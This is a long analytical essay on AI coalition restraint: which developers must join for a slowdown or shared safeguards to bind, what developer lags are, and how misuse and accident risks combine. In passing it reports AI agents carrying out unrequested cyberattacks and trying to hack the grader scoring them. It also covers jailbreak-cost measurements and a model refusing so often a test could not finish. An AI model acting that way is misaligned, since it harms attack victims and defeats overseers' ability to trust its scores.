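# Which AI Developers Must Join for Collective Restraint to Bind

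## The question and the developers it concerns

Collective restraint in artificial intelligence is an arrangement in which several companies that build advanced AI agree to slow down, or to apply the same safety measures, so that none of them has to do it alone. It is vulnerable to companies that do not agree. On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace of progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that prominent figures in Silicon Valley objected the same day, arguing that rivals abroad would use the time to close the gap. If every company outside the group would do that, restraint has to cover nearly the whole field to be worthwhile. If only some would, a smaller group might be enough, and the practical question is which companies it must include.

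*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay behind the endorsements, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI now does a growing part of the work of building the next AI, so capability could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly lower the risk, provided that researchers spend it on safety. A group of developers that can delay the field by only a few weeks would fall well short of that.

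### Terms

A *developer* is an organisation that trains its own large general-purpose AI models. Anthropic is a developer because it trains the Claude models, but an insurer that rents access to Claude to sort its claims is not. Journalists use "frontier models" to mean the large general-purpose systems that can handle the hardest tasks, as in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). The *frontier* is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a figure for 3 December 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368 on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That figure covers only models the public can use. Developers may have stronger private models, so the true frontier may be higher, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

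*Capability restraint* means deliberately slowing, capping or stopping the improvement of AI models. The usual word for it in the autumn of 2026 was *pacing*, which covers only the milder forms. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. One example of pacing is the "speed limit" he would like governments to agree on for AI models that develop improved versions of themselves. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei expects the United States and its adversaries to find this limit harder to agree on than either a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, or a deal to test models before release.

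*Safeguards* (misuse filters, security against theft, and testing before use) make a model less dangerous but leave its capability roughly unchanged. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, released in October 2026, shows how much can depend on them. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, found in the model card that Meta does not rule out the bare model reaching the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. Meta rates the same model "moderate or lower" when safety training and classifiers are added. Both ratings are Meta's own, and the company had not yet published its full safety report.

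A *coalition* is the set of developers that have agreed to the same restraint. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to forming one. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with offices, badges and laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. If both do so on the same terms, they will form a coalition of two that has agreed on inspection but not yet on the speed of development.

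Companies outside a coalition fall into several kinds. A *holdout* is an existing developer that could join but does not. If the four companies of 12 September had signed an agreement that day and Meta had declined an invitation to join, Meta would have been a holdout. One of Amodei's proposals is an agreement among companies in democratic countries. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, would be outside that agreement but would not be a holdout, because it would not have been invited. An *entrant* is a newly founded developer that may reach the frontier, such as Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with two partners in 2024.

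*Open weights* are model parameters that a developer has released for anyone to download, run and modify. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on 4 November 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code, and from models such as Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through an online interface. The distinction matters for restraint because a company that runs a model on its own machines can filter requests, ban users or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies that others have downloaded. Meta gave the open version of its Muse Spark model extra safety training because that version has to resist misuse without external guardrails, according to the model card quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026).

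### Two senses of "bind"

Restraint *binds* when it changes what the whole field does, including companies that promised nothing. This is the sense that decides who must join. In contract law, an agreement binds when the parties have to keep it, but here we call members doing what they promised compliance. Inspectors at each member's office can check compliance, but they can't tell whether the restraint binds, because that also depends on what happens elsewhere.

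Developers can keep an agreement to slow down while the frontier advances faster than the agreement allows them to. Suppose that a single scale measures the capability of three developers, A, B and C. A and B both start at 100, C starts at 80, and each gains 10 points a month. A and B then agree to gain no more than 5 points a month, and inspectors confirm that both comply. C stays outside the agreement and continues to gain 10. C catches up after four months, when all three are at 120, and leads from then on. After a year, A and B are at 160 and C is at 200.

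Without the agreement, the frontier would have been at 220 by then. Instead, C reaches 220 in month 14. Compliance has been perfect. A and B have given up half a year of progress and the lead, and the field as a whole is two months behind where it would have been.

If C also signs on the same terms and there are no other developers, the frontier reaches 220 in month 24, a full year late. But suppose there is also a D, which starts at 60 and gains 10 a month. D overtakes the three members after eight months and reaches 220 in month 16, so C's signature adds two months of delay instead of ten. A developer is *pivotal* if the restraint fails without it. For a coalition that wants a year's delay, C and D are both pivotal, and there may be an E. How many followers must join depends on how much delay the coalition needs and how the followers are spaced.

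The arithmetic is simplified because it leaves out anything C learns from the leaders. A follower that copies what the leaders publish and sell would lose some speed when they slowed down.

Both meanings came up in September, and critics did not always distinguish between them. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks would regard the whole effort as an election stunt or a bid for regulatory capture (rules that favour the companies they are supposed to control). That challenge concerns compliance. Sacks also raised the objection about China, which is separate because it would apply even if every American company kept its word.

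Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, to make promises verifiable, and limits on the rate of progress. A single company can bring in evaluators alone, but the limits need the rest of the industry, and some forms of them need government support because of legal obstacles. Amodei is guarded about whether such limits would bind. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by about as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party before those projects pull ahead. In the small case, this means that A and B should not slow down for longer than it takes C to catch them, unless someone can reach a deal with C.

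### The developers in December 2026

Any list of developers and their models goes out of date within weeks. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, announced Grok 4.6 on 12 August (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026), and Grok 4.7 followed less than six weeks later (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). By 19 November, Mowshowitz (2026) had reported new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single newsletter, *AI #195*. The table lists notable recent models from the established developers. The first four are the companies whose heads endorsed a slower pace in September.

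| Developer | Recent models | Open weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Mowshowitz; Riley; Lambert |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No for GPT-6.2; yes for gpt-oss (2025) | Mowshowitz; Lambert |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon, Hydrogen, Neon | No for Gemini; yes for Gemma 4 | Lambert; Mowshowitz; Lambert |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 | No for Grok 4.6, which customers use through Cursor and Grok Build | SpaceXAI; Deutscher |
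| Meta | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full, Muse Spark Open | No for Muse Wonder; yes for Muse Spark Open | Lambert |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Raschka |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen family, including Qwen3.5 | Yes for Qwen3.5, though not for every Qwen model | Lambert |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | Lambert |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Yes | Lambert |
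| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax M3 | Yes | Lambert |

Meta was not among the four September endorsers. A month later, its Muse Wonder Full came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and Lambert judged it similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Lambert was unsure whether to class Meta with Anthropic and OpenAI or one tier down, with Google and SpaceXAI. Either way, by mid-October the September endorsers did not include every leading developer.

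As the table shows, companies decide model by model whether to release the weights. OpenAI and Google sell their best models as a service and give away the weights of others. Meta launched the closed Muse Wonder models on 12 October and, three days later, announced an open-weight model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The claim in that title held only until 1 December, when Amazon, which few people would have put on a list of leading developers, opened the weights of Ergo, which Raschka ranks first among American open-weight models.

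Licences do little to change what open weights mean for restraint. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that earn above a set revenue and sell access to the model, and GLM-5.3's requires a security review from very large ones. Courts have yet to test most such terms, and Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's. A licence may well influence a listed company with a legal department, but it seems unlikely to stop someone who wants the model for an attack.

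Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces the Intelligence Index for 1 September, in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Most of the open ones come from China. In October, Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, leaving aside the newest models from Meta and the American company Reflection. A coalition of the leading closed developers would therefore be only months ahead of a group of models that nobody can withdraw. More are on the way from outside China. Reflection announced its first model, Beam, in October, and the French developer Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, both before the weights were out.

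Two newer companies do not fit the table. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Its first product, Tinker, let customers adapt other developers' open-weight models, so the company then had no weights of its own to publish or withhold.

Safe Superintelligence is a stranger case because by late July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Nvidia invested after a rare look at the company's secret research, in a deal that gives Safe Superintelligence roughly ten times its previous computing power. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. Until the company shows others something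 they can test, nobody outside it, except perhaps an investor, knows how far it is from the frontier, so a coalition would have to guess whether it needs the company as a member.

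## Why slowing capabilities and enforcing safeguards need different coalitions

Whether a coalition needs Safe Superintelligence, or any other company, depends on the coalition's aim. A coalition trying to slow frontier capabilities can ignore a developer that is far enough behind. But if the aim is to stop models from helping people build weapons, even a developer that is well behind can defeat it once its own model is good enough to help. Economists described this kind of difference decades ago, for problems such as flood defence.

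### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from anyone else. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. Hirshleifer's classic illustration of a weakest link, which *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* repeats, is an island whose residents build dykes against the sea. Water comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are.

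In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett used the three rules to explain why states solve some global problems and not others. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the sum, since it makes no difference which countries make the cuts, and no particular number of them has to take part. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest link and takes every country, because a virus that survives in one can spread again to the rest. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine follows the best shot, and one country was enough. A private American foundation paid for the research behind both vaccines, and people around the world have used them.

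*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses the rules to classify AI safety work. It treats shared standards for assessing models as a sum, basic monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI as a weakest link, and breakthroughs in methods for verifying systems as a best shot. A coalition of developers also has to classify the outcomes it wants to prevent, which don't correspond to these kinds of work.

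### Slowing the frontier

The frontier is by definition the highest capability any developer has reached, so it follows the best-shot rule. Under this rule, one willing country is enough to supply a vaccine. The same rule works against a coalition trying to slow capabilities, because a single unwilling developer can keep the frontier moving.

That developer has to be close, though. In the earlier example, A, B, C and D start at 100, 100, 80 and 60 and each gain 10 points a month, so A and B would reach 220 in month 12, C two months later and D four months later. A coalition that wants to delay this milestone by three months therefore needs C but not D. In general, it needs every developer whose lag is shorter than the delay it wants, so its joint lead caps the delay. A developer two years behind hardly matters to a six-month slowdown, however careless it is.

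All this assumes that outsiders keep to their old pace, but they could speed up through an effect like the trade leakage Barrett describes. When some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise, production shifts to countries that made no cuts, and pollution rises there. Customers, investors and engineers might leave A and B for C in the same way. Even if C gained only 12 points a month instead of 10, it would reach 220 just before month 12, and the agreement would have delayed nothing. A coalition that badly needs its three-month delay would be wise to recruit D too.

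### Preventing misuse

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that is capable enough and has weak enough safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past each model's safeguards. The cost varied more than a hundredfold. Two models withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, though they might not withstand others. An attacker could get past the other two cheaply. All four came from companies whose heads endorsed a slower pace about six weeks later, so developers can evidently agree about speed while their safeguards differ widely in strength.

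If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another, so a careful developer protects the public less when other developers are careless. Google DeepMind (2025) made this point about security, which it called a collective-action problem. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that certain mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly to models that reach critical capabilities. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the owner's filters, so one poorly secured company can undo the work of several well-secured ones.

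A coalition against misuse needs only the developers whose models have critical capabilities, because a model that can't help an attacker needs no safeguards against attackers. The weakest link is therefore the least protected model above some fixed level of danger. Suppose that level is 150 on the scale used above. A and B pass it in month 5, C in month 7 and D in month 9, so the coalition needs two members in month 5, three in month 7 and four in month 9. It keeps growing as more developers pass the level, because none drop back below it. D was not needed to slow the frontier, but a coalition to prevent misuse must include D from month 9.

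A slowdown by too few developers can make the misuse problem harder. If only A and B slow to 5 points a month, they reach 150 in month 10, after both C and D. C and D, which have made no commitments, are then the first two developers with a dangerous model.

A coalition to enforce safeguards needs developers that publish open weights, even if their models are behind the frontier. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Any filters on Zhipu's own service would not cover downloaded copies.

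Publishers of open models also have to join before they release a dangerous model, because a published model stays in circulation. A publisher that joins a month after such a release brings only its later models under the agreement. Members would also have to write the rule for publishers, because *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. The rule would have to favour protections that still work after a model is downloaded, such as leaving dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material.

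Hirshleifer gives some grounds for hope that such a large coalition is realistic. Voluntary contributors usually provide too little of a public good, but the shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together. On the island, a family that neglects its dyke floods itself along with everyone else, so it cannot rely on its neighbours' dykes to protect it.

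Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows when voluntary effort falls short in a weakest-link system, where reliability depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Let x be that lowest effort and P(x) the chance that the system holds, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before. Everyone values success at 1, but the cost of a unit of effort may differ between participants. The best common level of effort is where the marginal gain, P′(x), equals the average cost. Left to themselves, participants settle at best where P′(x) equals the highest cost, because the participant with that cost stops there and nobody else gains by doing more. The two levels coincide if all costs are equal. If costs differ, each new participant may have a higher cost than any before, and Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

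Safeguards may cost about the same for all developers that host their own models. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that at least one competitor already uses. But for a developer that publishes open weights, the only complete safeguard for a sufficiently dangerous model may be not to publish it. That is probably the highest cost any developer would face, and in Varian's model the developer with the highest cost sets the level of safeguards for everyone.

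States have achieved universal participation at least once, in eradicating smallpox. The campaign nearly failed, even though Barrett estimates that eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year and the campaign received roughly $100 million of outside help in total. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, but they could not stop vaccinating until the poorest countries had eliminated it too, and some of those lacked the means.

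The strict weakest-link rule exaggerates a little. Securing four models out of five has some value because, as FAR.AI notes, an attacker who has to go from model to model may give up or attract attention. Cornes (2007) calls such goods "weaker link" and treats Hirshleifer's rule as the extreme case. The value also depends on which model is left unprotected, since one barely above the danger level helps an attacker less than one at the frontier. A nearly complete coalition against misuse is therefore better than none, but the last few developers outside it account for a large share of the remaining danger.

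### Preventing accidents

An accident here means harm that a developer's own system causes without anyone trying to misuse it, such as the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents on targets that nobody had chosen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A company can do all of these things without a competitor's agreement.

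Each developer that adopts safeguards lowers the total risk, because the risks add up across companies. As an invented example, suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in any year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If three developers agree to precautions that halve their own risk, it falls to 1 − 0.99³ × 0.98², or about 6.8%. With one member it would be 8.7%, with two 7.8%, with four 5.9% and with all five 4.9%. Each developer that joins lowers the chance by a little under one percentage point, so there is no minimum membership below which joining is pointless.

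When risks are unequal, some developers reduce the total much more than others by joining. If one developer has a 6% risk and the other four have 1% each, the total is about 9.7%. If only the riskiest developer halves its risk, the total drops to 6.8%, a reduction that took three members when risks were equal. If only the other four halve theirs, the total is still 7.9%. The first developer to recruit is therefore the most accident-prone one, which may not be one of the leaders.

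The assumption of independence is doubtful, because developers use similar methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes train on one another's outputs. A flaw in one company's systems may well be in the others' too. In the extreme case, a single hidden cause has a 2% chance each year of producing accidents at all developers without precautions at once. The chance of at least one accident is then 2% instead of 9.6%, but precautions at three of the five companies don't lower it, because the other two are still exposed. Shared flaws therefore push accidents towards the weakest-link rule. The three members still have fewer accidents of their own, so the average number of accidents per year falls from 0.10 to 0.07 whether or not the risks are independent.

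### Safeguards that slow their users

The safeguards discussed so far take effort but don't slow down the developer using them. Anthropic addressed the harder case, in which safeguards cause delay, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a further justification for the change, which is that the old rules gave the company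 a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause.

A company near the front has an obvious interest in concluding that it should not stop, so the first argument deserves some suspicion. The arithmetic supports it only for safeguards that delay a developer by more than its lead. A is two months ahead of C. If A adopts a safeguard that causes a single one-month delay, it still leads by a month. If the delay is three months, C takes the lead. Shorter delays that recur with every model will also use up the lead eventually. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If that is right, leaders have some room to act alone.

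When a safeguard against misuse takes more time than that room allows, the coalition needs the members required for both aims, meaning every developer past the danger level and every developer whose lag is shorter than the time the safeguard takes. The second group can include companies whose models are not dangerous yet, because they would otherwise overtake the members while the members put the safeguard in place.

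### Accidents with global harm

Blomquist and colleagues put unsafe development under the weakest-link rule because a system built carelessly in one place could, like a disease outbreak, endanger people everywhere. The harm could spread that far, but its reach does not determine how the risks combine. Smallpox eradication fails if even one country does not eliminate the disease, whereas developers who take precautions make a disaster less likely even if another developer does not. With the five developers above, three careful members lower the yearly risk from 9.6% to 6.8%, regardless of how far the harm from an accident would spread.

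Global harm does change how much risk reduction is enough. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accident is about 64% if none of the five developers improves and 51% if three halve their risk. That reduction is worthwhile for accidents that people can clean up. But 51% is terrible for an accident nobody could recover from, and a coalition would presumably want to get that risk below some ceiling. If the ceiling were 10% over the decade, three members could eliminate their own risk and the two outsiders would still pose a 33% risk between them. Even one outsider would pose an 18% risk, so all five would have to join. The claim that accident prevention has no minimum coalition therefore holds for lowering the risk, but not for keeping it under a fixed limit.

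### Defence with a stronger model

Amodei also argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. An outsider's weak safeguards matter less if a leader's model finds and fixes security holes in widely used software before a model without safeguards can exploit them. One producer can supply a software fix to everybody, as with the polio vaccine, but the fix protects only the machines whose owners install it. Defence in biology is likely to be slower, because people have to manufacture and administer vaccines.

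Varian's model of attack and defence describes when a defender can deter an attacker. The chance that a system fails depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A more capable AI model lowers the cost of defending, so a few leading developers could make up for some of the members missing from a coalition against misuse, as long as their models stay well ahead of those without safeguards.

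That condition can conflict with slowing down. Without any agreement, A and B reach the danger level in month 5 and D in month 9, which gives defenders a four-month head start to find and fix what D's model could exploit. If only A and B slow down, D reaches the level a month before they do, so defenders have no head start. If all four slow to 5 points a month, A and B reach the level in month 10 and D in month 18, which doubles the head start to eight months.

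## How far behind the leaders other developers are

In the examples so far, C trails by two months and D by four, and both lags are obvious from the scale. Real lags are harder to measure. Estimates for one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, range from about two months to about eight. A coalition planning a four-month slowdown has to recruit DeepSeek if the lag is about two months, but can leave it out if the lag is about eight.

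### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, take the score of a follower's new model and find the first day on which a leader's model scored as high. If F(t) is the leaders' best score by date t, and the follower's model comes out on date r with score s, then

lag = r − (the earliest t for which F(t) ≥ s).

The scores have to come from a scale that stays useful for years. Models tend to max out a single test within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests, easy and hard, into one number, with nearly 40 in the first version. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those two.

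Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, became available to customers on 23 October 2026. It scored 162 on Epoch's index, according to a LessWrong comment by StanislavKrym replying to Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. According to the same comment, the first model to exceed that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, which puts the lag at exactly six months.

That reading is second-hand, and Epoch's published tables don't quite match it. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35 in a table from about May and 161.29 in a later table, so scores shift between versions, and both figures are below 162. If the score was still 161.29 in October, the first model past 162 would be one released after GPT-5.5 Pro. It could be Claude Fable 5, from June, which would make the lag four and a half months.

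Small shifts in score matter this much because the frontier rises slowly on this scale. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days, and the two-point revision of GPT-5.5 Pro's score to about seven weeks. Six months is a reasonable estimate of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, but it could easily be off by a month or two.

The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much closer to the leaders on another measure, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which Raschka used. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was only 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had already been selling access to Kimi for 12 days, so the company itself was 52 days behind.

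The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. By 3 December, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had risen from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Moonshot released its last two sets of weights about 100 days apart. A developer that is 64 days behind at each release, and releases every 100 days, is on average 114 days behind. Some studies report the lag at release and others the average over all days, and this difference alone can raise the reported lag from two months to nearly four.

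### Lags since 2024

Most published estimates of lag cover open-weight models or Chinese models, two groups that largely overlap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) measures the lag of open models with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own tests, some of them secret. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The table gives each model's lag at release.

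| Model | Released | Lag in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 2.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 2026 | about 6 | CAISI |
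| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | about 6 | StanislavKrym, from Epoch's index |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 5.7 | Raschka |

The 2024 figures are old and show no consistent trend. Meta was ten weeks behind the leaders in July 2024, and DeepSeek was almost ten months behind that December.

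Averages over longer periods are steadier. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. A later study, covering January to May 2026, found a lag of four months. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better, which favors the open model. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the four-month lag becomes six months.

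People who follow the AI race between the United States and China mostly give similar estimates of the American lead. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang wrote in November, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, that it was six to nine months.

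The release of Kimi K3 in July persuaded some observers that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in tests of coding the visible part of a website, known as front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

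### Tuning to the tests

Both models that CAISI measured look further behind on its tests than on the public index, most likely because developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Developers know which benchmarks customers look at and can train on similar problems, and sometimes the answers themselves end up in the training data. Scores then rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

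How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models depends on the test. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its own list of tests before seeing any results. On two mathematics contests from that list, V4 scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

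CAISI combines such results with a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4's. The older model closest to V4 was GPT-5, from August 2025, which is why the lag is given as eight months.

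Open models other than DeepSeek's also lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Epoch AI accepts that its own average estimates of the lag may be too short for this reason.

Tuning can't fully explain uneven scores, because models also differ in what they are good at. Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in Epoch's FrontierMath collection, where some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2% in cyberattack tests by the British and American government institutes, against an average of 76.2%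 for top American models. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in cyber ability than in general ability. CAISI put it level with a six-month-old model in general ability and with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

A coalition against misuse should therefore look at how far a developer lags in the dangerous skill and ignore the composite score. A coalition to slow the frontier has to choose which error to risk. If it trusts the private tests and they exaggerate the lag, it will recruit too few members and may be overtaken. Trusting public tests that understate the lag would only waste effort on recruiting a member it didn't need.

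Some widely quoted gaps measure differences in score rather than time. Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A small difference in score can take a week or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising and how close they are to the test's ceiling.

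### Unreleased models and computing power

Every lag so far is the time between two public releases, but a coalition needs to know when each company first had the capability. If the leader holds its models for h months before release and the follower holds its own for f months, the true lag is the public lag plus h minus f. For example, if the public lag is six months, the leader waits three months, and the follower waits two weeks, the true lag is eight and a half months. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as its second reason for thinking its estimate is too low.

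Chinese developers may be less far behind than their public models suggest if they also keep models private. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that they do, and that outsiders know little about what those models are capable of. A company that competes for customers with open weights seems unlikely to withhold its best model for long, though a government project might.

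Developers with equal scores can also have unequal computing power. An index measures how well one copy of a model does on a task, but a company with more chips can run more copies. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. If developers in both countries had the same model, the Americans could use about seven times as many copies to build the next one.

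The copies may also cost more to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). But it generated 150 million tokens (word fragments) to complete the tests, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The extra tokens use computing power, which is a problem for a developer short of chips.

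### How close the American leaders are to each other

Few studies report lags among American developers, but we can calculate them from Epoch's scores. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9, a level OpenAI had reached with GPT-5 three and a half months earlier. That lag was gone by 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9). Google passed both two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), and OpenAI retook the lead on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7).

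Meta's Muse Spark reached 155.1 on 8 April, two months after the leaders. The last SpaceXAI score in these tables is from July 2025, when Grok 4 was about level with OpenAI's three-month-old o3. Differences of about a point are well within the error, so the order at any moment means little. But the largest of these lags is under four months, and the lead changed hands repeatedly.

Tests of a narrower skill can show wider gaps between the same companies. *DAYJOB*, by the data company Surge AI, reports results on 60 coding tasks meant to test an experienced engineer's judgement. Anthropic's best model scored 50.6% and OpenAI's 33.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder both scored 16.1%, slightly below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sixty tasks is a small sample, and Surge sells training data to developers, but the ranking gives some reason to doubt that every American developer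 is ahead of every Chinese one.

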